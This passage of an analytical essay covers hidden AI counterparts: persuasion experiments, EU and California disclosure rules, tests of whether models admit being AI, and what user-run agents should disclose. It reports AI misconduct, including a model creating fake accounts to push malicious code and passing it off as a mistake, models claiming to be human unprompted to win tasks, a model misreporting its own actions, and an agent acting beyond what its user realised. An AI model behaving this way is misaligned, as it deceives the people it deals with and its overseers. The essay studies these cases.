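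The title overstates the contrast between perceptions and influence, because the two warnings may also have reduced the AI's influence a little. They lowered people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far short of the 0.11 to 0.18 by which they lowered trust. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, which are larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

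### Arguing with a supposed human

Two experiments come closer to testing a hidden AI, because some participants believed they were arguing with a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or other doubtful claim that they believed, and GPT-4o argued against it. Some read that they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". In the expert group, 45 percent later described their counterpart in terms that implied a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

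Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for other doubtful beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the facts and evidence caused the drop. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin cautioned that the source might still matter in other settings.

People who knew they were talking to an AI were less persuaded when the subject was COVID-19. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each of them held. Some knew their counterpart was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable,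 the researchers used delays, occasional spelling mistakes and availability only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 among those who thought they were talking to a human. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

Part of the gap may come from whom the researchers left out. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their counterpart was human, and about 182 remained in that group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been

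(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 = 8.7 points,

which is close to the 7.1 among people who knew about the AI. If the doubters had instead moved by 7.1 points as well, the average would have been 11.0.

Taken at face value, the published averages give H = 12.9 and U = 7.1 in the notation used earlier, where a larger number means more persuasion. There is no figure for L, the change that remains after people find out late. L would be 12.9 if people kept their new view entirely, and 7.1 if they gave up only the part of the change that came from believing their counterpart was human. It could be close to zero if they felt so cheated that they went back to the conspiracy theory. Ballot and colleagues told everyone the truth at the end, so they could have measured L by asking for one more rating afterwards.

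### Does distrust spread?

A person who learns that a counterpart was an AI may come to distrust whoever used it, AI in general, or other people's messages. Researchers have measured the first two effects but have hardly studied the third.

Distrust does spread to the people behind an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point. The AI label alone had neither effect. People also trusted the CDC itself less when they learned that it had hidden its use of AI.

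Smith and colleagues asked the same four questions about AI in general at the start of their study and after the debriefing. Belief that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell most, from 5.03 to 4.52 out of 7 among people first told at the debriefing and from 4.83 to 4.26 among those warned during the chat. Both groups also became less inclined to think that AI gives useful advice, and less comfortable acting on that advice without checking it.

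The exception was the statement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the warned group but only from 4.60 to 4.54 in the other, a drop that could easily be chance. Perhaps people who had watched the manipulation happen drew a broader lesson from it than people who heard about it afterwards.

The revelation may not be the only cause of these declines. Nobody in the study talked to an honest AI, and nobody answered the general questions between the conversation and the debriefing, so an unpleasant conversation could have contributed. Participants also answered the questions minutes after reading about a manipulative AI, when almost anyone would be wary.

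*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a smaller effect in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Warning people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party made it less persuasive and lowered trust in AI chatbots in general by 0.10 standard deviations. Because the warning was about bias and came before the conversation, this drop in trust is only a rough guide to the effect of learning afterwards that a counterpart was an AI.

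Nobody seems to have tested whether finding out about one hidden AI makes people suspect the next person who writes to them. Some increase would be reasonable. Suppose someone believes that a share *p* of the strangers who message them are AIs, and holds this view about as firmly as if it came from *n* past conversations. After one discovery, the estimate should become

(*np* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

To use invented numbers, if someone estimates from 20 past conversations that 5 percent of their counterparts are AIs, learning that the next one was an AI raises the estimate to 9.5 percent. If the estimate rests on 1,000 conversations, it barely changes. But the discovery also shows that this person can't reliably spot an AI, so some of the past counterparts they took for humans may have been AIs too. Even someone who had felt quite sure of their estimate may therefore have good reason to become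 much more suspicious.

### Suspecting a human

This suspicion also hurts people who write their own messages. Researchers often put AI labels on things that people made, so several experiments show what happens when someone mistakes human work for an AI's. With these labels, the CDC's posts lost some credibility, and the human bargainers in Godazgar and colleagues' study earned 18 percent less.

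Long and colleagues also discuss the "replicant effect", which Jakesch and others reported in 2019 from experiments with Airbnb hosts' profiles. People mistrusted hosts whose profiles they thought an AI had written, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Someone who discovers one hidden AI learns that they encounter such a mix in their own life, so the effect might appear more widely after a discovery, though the experiments didn't test that.

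These studies show the harm suspicion does but not how often it arises. Few people seem to have suspected the CDC of using AI for its posts in December 2024. Long and colleagues found that denying AI use did not make the posts significantly more credible than saying nothing about it, although a denial should have reassured suspicious readers.

People may be warier now. About a third of the participants Ballot and colleagues told they were talking to a human said they had doubts. They were right, but the experiment had no human counterparts, so we can't tell how many people would have doubted a real journalist just as much. Adding human counterparts would let researchers measure false suspicion directly, and having half the participants first learn that their counterpart in an earlier conversation was a hidden AI would show whether discovery increases it.

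While hidden AIs remain a minority, even people who are moderately good at spotting them would mostly suspect humans. Players in Müller and Choong's voice game caught about 70 percent of the fake clips but also doubted more than a third of the genuine ones. If people judged messages equally well, and 50 of every 1,000 messages came from an AI, they would correctly suspect 35 of the AI messages but also about 330 of the 950 human ones, so nine out of ten suspicions would be wrong. Most people never judge their messages this way, but someone who has just been fooled may start to.

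## What do disclosure rules require, and do AI systems admit what they are?

Someone who has discovered one hidden AI and now doubts every stranger's messages would have less to worry about if AI systems had to identify themselves. Laws in the EU and California require this in some situations. Where no law applies, or someone breaks it, a suspicious person can still ask, but the answer helps only if it is honest.

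The table compares three of these laws as they stood in December 2026. The third row is about people like Matt Robb, whose AI agent dealt with a stranger on private business.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | California's BOT Act | California's companion-chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The company that provides the AI | Anyone using a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | The company that runs the companion platform |
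| When | By the first interaction | No time stated | No time stated for adults; reminders every three hours for known minors |
| Private user's agent | Covered, through its provider | Rarely covered | Probably not covered |
| After an undisclosed exchange | No duty to tell people | No duty to tell people | No duty to tell people, but an injured person can sue |

### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. A provider is the company or other body that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

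The European Commission explains how it interprets this duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On the Commission's reading, one prominent notice before the conversation starts will usually be enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant" without saying that it is an AI. Companion apps, health or financial advice and services that children use will probably also need reminders. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it.

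Providers do not have to give notice where it is obvious that the counterpart is an AI. The test is whether an average member of the audience, reasonably well-informed and observant, would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant for professional programmers would meet this test, but a chatbot on an online help desk might not. The Commission points out that people can know chatbots exist and still not recognise one when they talk to it, which fits the detection experiments described earlier.

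The guidelines deal with AI agents directly. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates must disclose that it is an AI and also on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whom the agent will meet, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. (Messages that two AI systems exchange in the background, and that no person is meant to see, are exempt.)

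The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users, but the duty to identify an agent falls on its provider. If Usman had bought his keyboard in the EU, Robb, as a private seller, would not have had to tell him he was dealing with an AI, but Meta would have had to design Muse to identify itself in its first reply. It is less certain whether Muse would also have had to name Robb, because Article 50 requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the represented person comes from the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the article.

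The rule mostly doesn't cover people who get an AI to write something and then send it themselves. The husband who gave his wife cards written by ChatGPT had nothing to disclose under Article 50(1), since she never interacted with ChatGPT. A further duty to label AI content covers only deepfakes and texts that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't bind private individuals. An agent's messages are also exempt if a person properly reviews and sends them as the main party to the conversation. Having the chance to read them isn't enough, and tapping "approve" without reading them probably isn't either.

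Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, except for light editing. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Recipients can't see these marks, so they don't count as telling the recipient, but they may let someone with the right tool discover months later that an AI wrote a letter.

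Article 50 does not require a provider that hid an AI to tell people afterward. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the supervising authority, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The fine doesn't compensate the person who complained. The law may also have caused some people to find out late, because those who had been chatting with an undisclosed bot in July could have learned it was an AI at the start of their first session in August.

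EU consumer law adds a different duty, which concerns the product being sold. A trader selling a virtual coach or a companion app may have to tell customers before they sign up that it runs on AI, even if they would easily notice this once they used it. The duty applies only to traders, so it doesn't cover a private person whose AI agent negotiates the price of a keyboard.

The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, subject to the usual ethical standards. Researchers can therefore still hide that a counterpart is an AI to study how participants react when they find out.

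### California's laws

California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

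A private individual can break this law, because its definition of a person, reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 17940*, includes natural persons as well as companies. Most people who use an AI agent still wouldn't break it, because the user has to intend to mislead. Robb didn't know that the conversation was happening. The law also covers only bots, defined as automated accounts where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not a person's (quoted in Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks, 2018). Muse wrote from Robb's own account, which may not qualify if he also used it himself. The Act would more likely apply to a buyer who set up an account for his agent and told it to invent a daughter.

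The Act does not cover friendship or most persuasion. The Zurich researchers' comments on r/ChangeMyView were not meant to sell anything or influence an election, so the same experiment on Californians would probably not have violated it.

The Act sets no deadline for disclosure, but a bot that identifies itself only after the customer has paid, as one did in the sales-call experiment by Luo and colleagues, probably does not comply. The notice has to be reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with, and after the sale it comes too late to prevent the deception the Act targets.

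Customers who learn that their counterpart was an AI can't sue under the Act, according to Perkins Coie (2019), though California's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under a separate unfair competition law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have changed the Act's disclosure rules, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

The California Legislature's newer companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers some of the relationships that the BOT Act leaves out. It applies to AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not to bots used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company that runs the platform must give clear notice that it isn't one. The company must always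 tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

This duty concerns the platform's own users, most of whom signed up knowing they would talk to an AI. If a man had a companion chatbot write to women on a dating app, the women wouldn't be users of the chatbot's platform, so the law probably wouldn't require anyone to tell them about the AI. The law gives people more recourse after a violation than the other two laws do. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But they have to discover the violation first, and the company has no duty to help them do so.

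California's rule on automated phone calls is stricter in one respect, because it requires consent. According to a California Assembly analysis of the stalled bill, a live person must speak first, name any business or organisation behind the call, and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording. The caller must also say if the recording uses an artificial voice. The rule covers machines that dial automatically and play prerecorded messages. It may not apply to a private user's agent that holds a conversation, such as the assistant that phoned the Korean recruiter to move an interview. The rule also governs the start of the call and doesn't require anyone to ring back afterwards.

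*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed limits on chatbot sessions in September as part of a set of laws to protect children.

A bill about employment comes closer to requiring disclosure afterwards. Under California's Senate Bill 947, employers who rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone would have to give the employee a "postuse notice" with the decision and have a human corroborate the system's output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. It covers decision-making tools rather than counterparts in conversation, but it shows that a legislature can write a duty to tell people afterwards.

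### What developers ask of their models

AI developers publish their own rules for how their models should behave and what customers may do with them. Wynne observes in *Is This a Bot?* that these rules and the EU and US laws share the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI.

Anthropic calls its rules for its model Claude a constitution, and Semafor quotes it as saying that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". A model that followed this would not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asked. It is less clear what the rule implies for a model that doesn't mention being an AI. Muse, a Meta product not bound by Anthropic's rules, shows the difficulty. It never claimed to be human, but its message to Usman, "yep I'm here!", makes sense only if a person is waiting indoors.

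Models also break their developers' rules. Semafor reports that in safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models set up fake accounts to urge a human software developer to accept malicious code. It then passed the code off as an innocent mistake. The test was about offensive hacking, so the model was pursuing its assigned task, but AISI called the activity directed at real people unsanctioned.

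### The case for disclosure on request

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, argue in *Disclosure by Design* that every conversational AI should say it is an AI when directly asked. They see this as a minimum that should apply everywhere, alongside other methods such as labels and watermarks.

Their main argument is that a label depends on whoever builds the product. A fraudster will leave it out, a careless company may forget it, and a phone call has no screen to show it on. Watermarks are more useful for checking content afterwards than during a live call, where detection is still difficult. If honesty about being an AI is part of how the model behaves, it should be present in every product that uses the model.

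Requiring AI systems to disclose what they are when asked also leaves room for role-play. Gausen and colleagues distinguish what a system is from the part it plays. A chatbot can stay in character and answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", but it has to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. Users decide when to step outside the story, so those who enjoy it aren't constantly reminded that they're talking to an AI.

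They rejected a universal safe word that would always make an AI identify itself. Only people who had heard of it could use it, an English phrase would help few people who don't speak English, and attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore. Ordinary questions are harder to block completely, so a fraudster would have to do more work or risk a victim asking one.

### Whether models answer honestly

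Gausen and colleagues tested whether six current models meet this standard: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek's V3-0324, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B and EVI, from the voice company Hume. They combined 20 versions of the question with 35 sets of background instructions and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 text tests per model. GPT-4o and EVI also received spoken questions in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 voice tests each. Evasive answers and claims to be human both counted as failures.

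Most models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time when instructed to be a helpful assistant, though EVI did so much less often. Giving the model a simple human persona cut the rate to below 50 percent for most text models. When instructed to hide that it was an AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to be honest when asked raised the rates only a little, and they stayed below 25 percent.

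These tests used 20 machine-generated questions, all in English, with one question per conversation. *RealityTest* (2026), also from AISI, used questions from the public. The researchers first asked 503 people in the UK whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with an AI, and 63 percent had, mostly with customer service. They added rarer cases, such as scams and dating, from Reddit. They then gave 784 people in 49 countries scenarios based on these reports and asked what each would write or say next to find out if they were dealing with an AI. The 3,152 responses were in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

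The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The role instructions didn't mention disclosure. The text models' disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent, and the speech models' from 10 to 57 percent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 92 percent, compared with 66 percent for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 86 percent, but the older GPT-4o only 13 percent. Google's models had some of the lowest rates in both text and speech.

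The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Wording accounted for 26 percent of the variation in disclosure in text and 37 percent in speech, compared with 18 and 10 percent for the model. Even Haiku answered some phrasings honestly less than half the time. A person who gets an evasive reply might do better to ask again in other words. Models also disclosed less often in scenarios involving deception, such as scams, than in customer service, even though the person asking had more to lose in the deceptive scenarios.

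For the three best models of each kind, the researchers also varied the instructions. One sentence telling the model to conceal that it was an AI reduced disclosure to between 3 and 27 percent. Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90 percent, when it had no role to play, to below 5 percent. Longer conversations had no consistent effect, and after 20 turns the same model might disclose more or less often than at the start, depending on the subject.

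These results weaken the argument that honesty built into a model will persist wherever it is used. Gausen and colleagues call disclosure the only safeguard that companies using the model can't remove by themselves, but in both studies one sentence removed most of it. They acknowledge this gap and propose training models to stay honest about being an AI, whatever persona or style a customer requests. The high disclosure rates without a persona suggest this is feasible.

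Both studies tested what a model does when somebody asks whether it is an AI. Wynne's IsThisABotBench tests models acting as agents with a task to complete. All eight leading models concealed that they were AI when the operator, the company or person deploying the model, told them to. Seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it. These are counts of models, so they don't show how often each one lied. The second result is more worrying for AI agents, because someone who sends an agent to get a good price may never think of telling it to pose as a person, and the agent may do so anyway to get a better deal. The bargaining experiments described earlier suggest that human buyers often do get better deals.

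A low score on these tests doesn't by itself prove that a developer has broken the law. The tests by Gausen and colleagues and in *RealityTest* took place before Article 50 applied, and Article 50 covers finished systems, not the models inside them. If a bank builds a customer service bot on GPT-4o and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider and has to make sure the bot identifies itself. The Commission encourages the company that supplies the model to help, but doesn't require it to. The bank could add a label and a filter that catches questions about identity. If it relied on GPT-4o's own answers, it would probably fail to comply.

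### People who never ask

Disclosure on request doesn't help people who don't suspect they are dealing with an AI. Gausen and colleagues give the example of kidnapping scams, in which a parent hears a clone of their child's voice begging for help. Few parents would think to ask whether the voice was an AI.

Even people who suspect they are talking to an AI often don't ask. The participants in *RealityTest* were explicitly told to find out what they were talking to, yet only 31 percent of their responses asked directly. Another 18 percent asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11 percent set a test, such as asking for a video call. About 3 percent tried a trick that might confuse an AI. The remaining 37 percent didn't clearly probe, partly because some participants misunderstood the task and others checked in different ways or left the conversation.

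Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios. AISI's *RealityTest*, a shorter account of the study, suggests that this is because people don't want to ask a question that might offend a real match. People with more experience of AI were more likely to ask directly, so protection that depends on asking may also be weakest for those who know least about AI.

A rough calculation shows how much is lost before the model's honesty matters. Suppose that one in ten people talking to a hidden AI becomes suspicious, which is an invented figure. If 31 percent of them ask directly and the AI is as honest as Haiku 4.5, the share who learn the truth by asking is

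0.10 × 0.31 × 0.92 = 2.9 percent.

A perfectly honest AI would raise this only to 3.1 percent, though the true share could be higher because real people can ask more than once and an indirect question may also reveal the AI. Making models more honest is worth doing for the people who ask, but nearly everyone else in this example would still be deceived, and companies could still profit from customers who assume they are talking to a person.

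Falsely denying being an AI can do more harm than staying silent, because it can remove a justified suspicion, as it did for the participant in the WhatsApp study who asked and believed the denial. But a false denial may strengthen the person's legal position if they later try to get out of a contract.

A truthful answer would have spared that participant the rest of the week, but it would have come too late for what they had already confided. Disclosure on request is retroactive for anything said before the question, with whatever loss of trust that brings. The EU guidelines avoid this by requiring an honest answer to anyone who asks and a notice at the start for people who wouldn't ask.

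## What should an AI agent acting for a user disclose, and when?

In the EU, the company that provides an AI agent now has to make it identify itself as an AI. Elsewhere the law mostly leaves this to companies and their users. The EU rule doesn't cover other things that people dealing with the agent might want to know, such as whether it has the authority to agree to a sale.

Agents now contact people about many kinds of everyday business. Bell (2026), in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*, reported that Muse could shop, send emails and plan trips when Meta launched it in September 2026. Since November, subscribers who pay at least $20 a month have also been able to have it phone US businesses to book a table or deal with customer service. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, a rival, Grok Bot, can already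 phone private individuals who have consented.

OpenAI's agents, called dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A dot might also detect that a TV the user bought has dropped in price by $300 and start a refund request once the user approves, or help rearrange volunteers' shifts for an event, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The shop's staff and the volunteers may be dealing with an AI that somebody else chose to use.

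What the other person learns about an agent depends partly on the channel. Muse wrote to Usman from Robb's own account and didn't mention AI. *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses* (Sharma, 2026) reported in December that users can now forward messages to a dot or copy it into a conversation. Other people in the conversation can then see the dot's address, which helps if they recognise it as an AI's. On the phone, a business can judge only by the voice. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers, so some evidently realise early in the call that they are talking to an AI.

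According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. These controls protect the user, but the recipient of a message can't see them and so doesn't know whether anyone decided to send it.

### How much the user delegates

A user can write a message with an AI's help, approve an AI's draft, or let the agent act alone. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton's dot, an OpenAI agent, drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions and declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule. The radio show would have received the same refusal whether or not Newton had read it first.

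When users write with AI help, they decide what to say, so the recipient can usually treat the message as theirs. A user who reads and approves a draft has also adopted its contents, though the recipient may overestimate how much thought went into it. The case for disclosure is strongest when an agent acts alone, because there may be nobody on its side who knows the message exists. The recipient will assume that a person knows about the arrangement and may act on that assumption, as Usman did when he took his family across Toronto.

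Users can be wrong about how much they have delegated. Robb said he learned of Usman's visit only when Muse told him afterwards. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that David Singleton of Meta said he was looking into the case. Singleton added that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Both accounts could be true if Robb had approved something broad without realising that it could bring a stranger to his door. The recipient cares whether the user has read a particular message, so permission granted last week shouldn't count as approval of it.

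### What to disclose

In *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024), 16 researchers, designers and engineers reviewed a draft of the EU's disclosure rule and raised 149 questions about it, including "How much should you communicate?" The main things an agent could disclose are that it is an AI, whom it acts for, what it may commit to, whether a person will read the reply, and what it is trying to achieve.

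Knowing that the counterpart is an AI lets people decide how much to confide and what to double-check. If Usman had known, he could have asked whether Robb was expecting him. The best argument against disclosure is that it can hurt the represented person even when the agent behaves perfectly, since a business may hang up or a seller may offer worse terms. Another argument, that the agent is only a tool, is fair when AI helps with the wording of a message, since nobody announces that they used a spellchecker. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* similarly calls dots "an extension of you", but that description doesn't fit an agent that invites someone to its user's home without the user realising.

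When an AI agent names the person it represents, the other side has someone to hold to the bargain. But a person looking for a flat after leaving a violent partner has good reason not to want their name sent to twenty landlords. Human agents can keep a client's identity secret, but in English and American law the agent is then normally personally bound by the deal, so the other side still has someone to pursue. An AI can't take on that responsibility. A reasonable compromise is for the AI to say at first that it acts for a private individual, and to give the name before anyone is committed.

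An agent should also make clear what it can agree to, because otherwise the other side can't tell a firm yes from a provisional one. It can disclose the kind of authority it has, for example "I can agree a price, but Matt has to confirm the pickup," and keep any price limit private, since a buyer whose agent announces that it may spend up to $180 will probably pay $180. After Usman's visit, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups, which would have been useful for buyers to know too.

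Such a statement helps only if it is accurate. OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to the summary of Newton's report. It would be safer for the company to generate the statement from the user's actual settings than to let the model describe its own powers.

People may also want to know who will read or hear what they say. They may be more candid with what they believe is a machine, and can later learn that a person was involved. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported that in Meta's internal trials, call-centre workers made some of the phone calls that users had asked Muse to make. An employee wrote that one tester learned this only after the call and worried about information they had shared on the assumption that an AI would be calling.

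A person who gets a call from Meta's Muse agent may not know that its user receives a transcript and a summary. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, also raises the concern that the agent may remember things about its users' friends, family and contacts. An agent often can't predict whether its user will read a reply, but it can tell the other person who will be able to. For example, "Sam can read this conversation" is short and stays true even if Sam never reads it.

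The hardest question is when an agent should disclose its aim. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling a chatbot as AI barely changed its influence, while revealing its instructions halved that influence. Knowing an agent's aim may therefore protect people from manipulation better than knowing that it is an AI. But a buyer doesn't have to announce that he wants a low price, because sellers expect that. It seems enough to require disclosure when the other side wouldn't guess the aim, as when an agent contacts sellers only to test how far they will drop their prices. The same goes for a company's own interest in the outcome. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which may give it an interest in closing a sale even when neither the buyer nor the seller would mind losing it.

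Putting all this in an opening message would make it long, and in one small experiment described earlier, a detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust but a one-line disclosure did not. "I'm an AI assistant writing for Sam, who can read your replies" covers three of the five points. The agent can state its authority when an agreement is close.

### When to disclose

If an agent discloses that it is an AI at first contact, the other person has not yet confided, promised or spent anything, so nobody has to undo anything later. The disadvantage falls on the person the agent represents, and it may be greatest for those who most need an agent. If someone can't use the phone because of a disability and a business hangs up on their AI caller, they may have no other way to get through. *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (Loosemore, 2026) suggests that accepting a call from an agent like Muse could count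 as one of the reasonable adjustments that UK law requires services to make for disabled people. Loosemore also worries that people will misuse the Equality Act to force their agents on services.

If disabled people had to hide the AI to get served, they would depend on nobody finding out. A better solution is for the agent to identify itself and for the business to stay on the line. This needn't reveal the disability, provided that plenty of other people use agents too. (If mainly disabled people used them, saying "I'm an AI assistant" would disclose more than the caller might want.)

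Disclosure on request disadvantages the user much less because it affects only conversations in which somebody asks. It also spares people who don't care from repeated notices. But as the previous section showed, most deceived people never ask, so it can supplement an opening notice but not replace it.

The agent could instead wait to disclose that it is an AI until just before the other person commits or confides. The user would get a fair hearing first, and the other person could still walk away. In a purchase, the agent can easily identify this moment because it knows when it is about to agree a price. By then, however, the seller may have spent half an hour on the conversation and made concessions to a supposed human. People also rarely give warning before they confide something. The woman selling her late son's bicycle would have told Alex about him in the middle of a chat about collection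 times. Late disclosure is therefore defensible for commitments but not for confidences, unless the agent keeps the conversation strictly to business.

Disclosing the AI afterwards can't restore a choice the person has already lost, but it can let them correct a mistaken belief, cancel an unwanted appointment or withdraw an overgenerous discount. The best reason for staying quiet is that the truth may hurt someone who has nothing left to decide. For example, someone who thanked a friendly stranger a year ago and has forgotten about it gains little from learning that the stranger was an AI. But the party that hid the AI is a poor judge of whether to stay quiet, because it also benefits from silence. It should say nothing only when it is clear that the person no longer relies on the false belief and has no remedy to pursue.

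### Why hiding can pay

Even users who agree that agents should identify themselves may prefer that their own doesn't. Suppose that hiding the AI gains the user *g*, that the other side discovers it with probability *p*, and that discovery costs the user *C*. On average, hiding pays whenever

g > pC.

This is the earlier break-even rule for a firm's ratings, with *g* = H − U and *C* = H − L. It now applies to anything the user values, including money.

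Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is buying a used camera. The seller would hold out for $20 more if he knew he was dealing with an AI, so *g* is $20. There is a 10 percent chance that he finds out, which would cost the buyer $100 through a cancelled deal and a bad review. *pC* is therefore $10, and the buyer can expect to come out $10 ahead by hiding the AI. But the seller loses $20 on the price whether or not he finds out. If he does, he also loses the equivalent of $60 in wasted time and annoyance, and he ignores messages from agents from then on, which costs those agents' users a total of $150.

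| | Average effect of hiding the AI |
|---|---|
| The buyer | $20 − 0.10 × $100 = +$10 |
| The seller | −$20 − 0.10 × $60 = −$26 |
| Later users of agents | −0.10 × $150 = −$15 |
| Everyone together | −$31 |

The buyer gains $10, but everyone together loses $31. The $20 price difference is a transfer from seller to buyer, so the whole $31 loss comes from the chance of discovery. If nobody could ever find out, the total loss would be zero, and any objection to hiding the AI would have to be moral, for instance that the seller had a right to bargain with accurate information.

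A marketplace could make hiding unprofitable by raising either the chance of discovery, *p*, or the cost to the buyer, *C*. The cost would have to be at least $200 if the chance of discovery were 10 percent, or the chance would have to be at least 20 percent if the cost remained $100.

The company behind an agent is more likely to face a discovery than a single user is, because it is exposed to many users' deals. If the agent hides that it is an AI in 20 such deals, each with an independent 10 percent risk of discovery, the chance that at least one seller finds out is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A company whose reputation suffers from any discovery therefore has more reason than a single buyer to insist on disclosure. But a company that takes a cut of each sale also has a reason to overlook concealment.

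Hiding that an agent is an AI may also become more tempting as more agents disclose it. El Ali and colleagues discuss the "implied truth effect", where labels on some content lead people to assume that unlabelled content is accurate. Similarly, if most agents identify themselves, people may assume that any message without a notice is from a human. So voluntary disclosure may need some enforcement to last.

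The user doesn't have to intend any of this. Wynne's tests, described in the previous section, suggest that an agent may pose as human without instructions if doing so helps with its task. Asking for "the best price you can get" may be enough to prompt this. But *g* can shrink or turn negative when an agent has a good record. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, players came to prefer labelled bots that had repaid them well.

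### Three cases

The table gives a recommendation for each of three tasks and separates the evidence from the moral judgment behind it.

| | Recommended disclosure | What experiments show | What is a moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a table | The agent says at the start that it is an AI and whom the booking is for | Drivers were about 11 percent less likely to respond to a voice bot that identified itself | The diner should accept a small cost so that staff know who is calling |
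| Negotiating a price | The agent says at the start that it is an AI, and states what it can agree to before any deal | Bargainers earned about 18 percent less when others saw them as AI | The other side's interest in knowing outweighs the user's gain from hiding |
| Sending condolences | The agent does not send them alone; the user mentions AI help if it supplied the sentiment | Readers lose more trust in the author of a personal message than of a factual text | The bereaved person is owed the sender's own attention |

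A restaurant mainly needs to know that someone will turn up, and a diner can be just as reliable when an agent makes the booking. Hiding the AI therefore does little harm, but disclosing it takes only a few seconds. The restaurant has a stronger interest in knowing whether the diner holds other tables for the same evening, which the AI label doesn't reveal. An agent can easily reserve at five places and let its user choose on the night. If staff ask about other bookings, the agent should answer truthfully, and the restaurant could fairly refuse a diner who won't commit.

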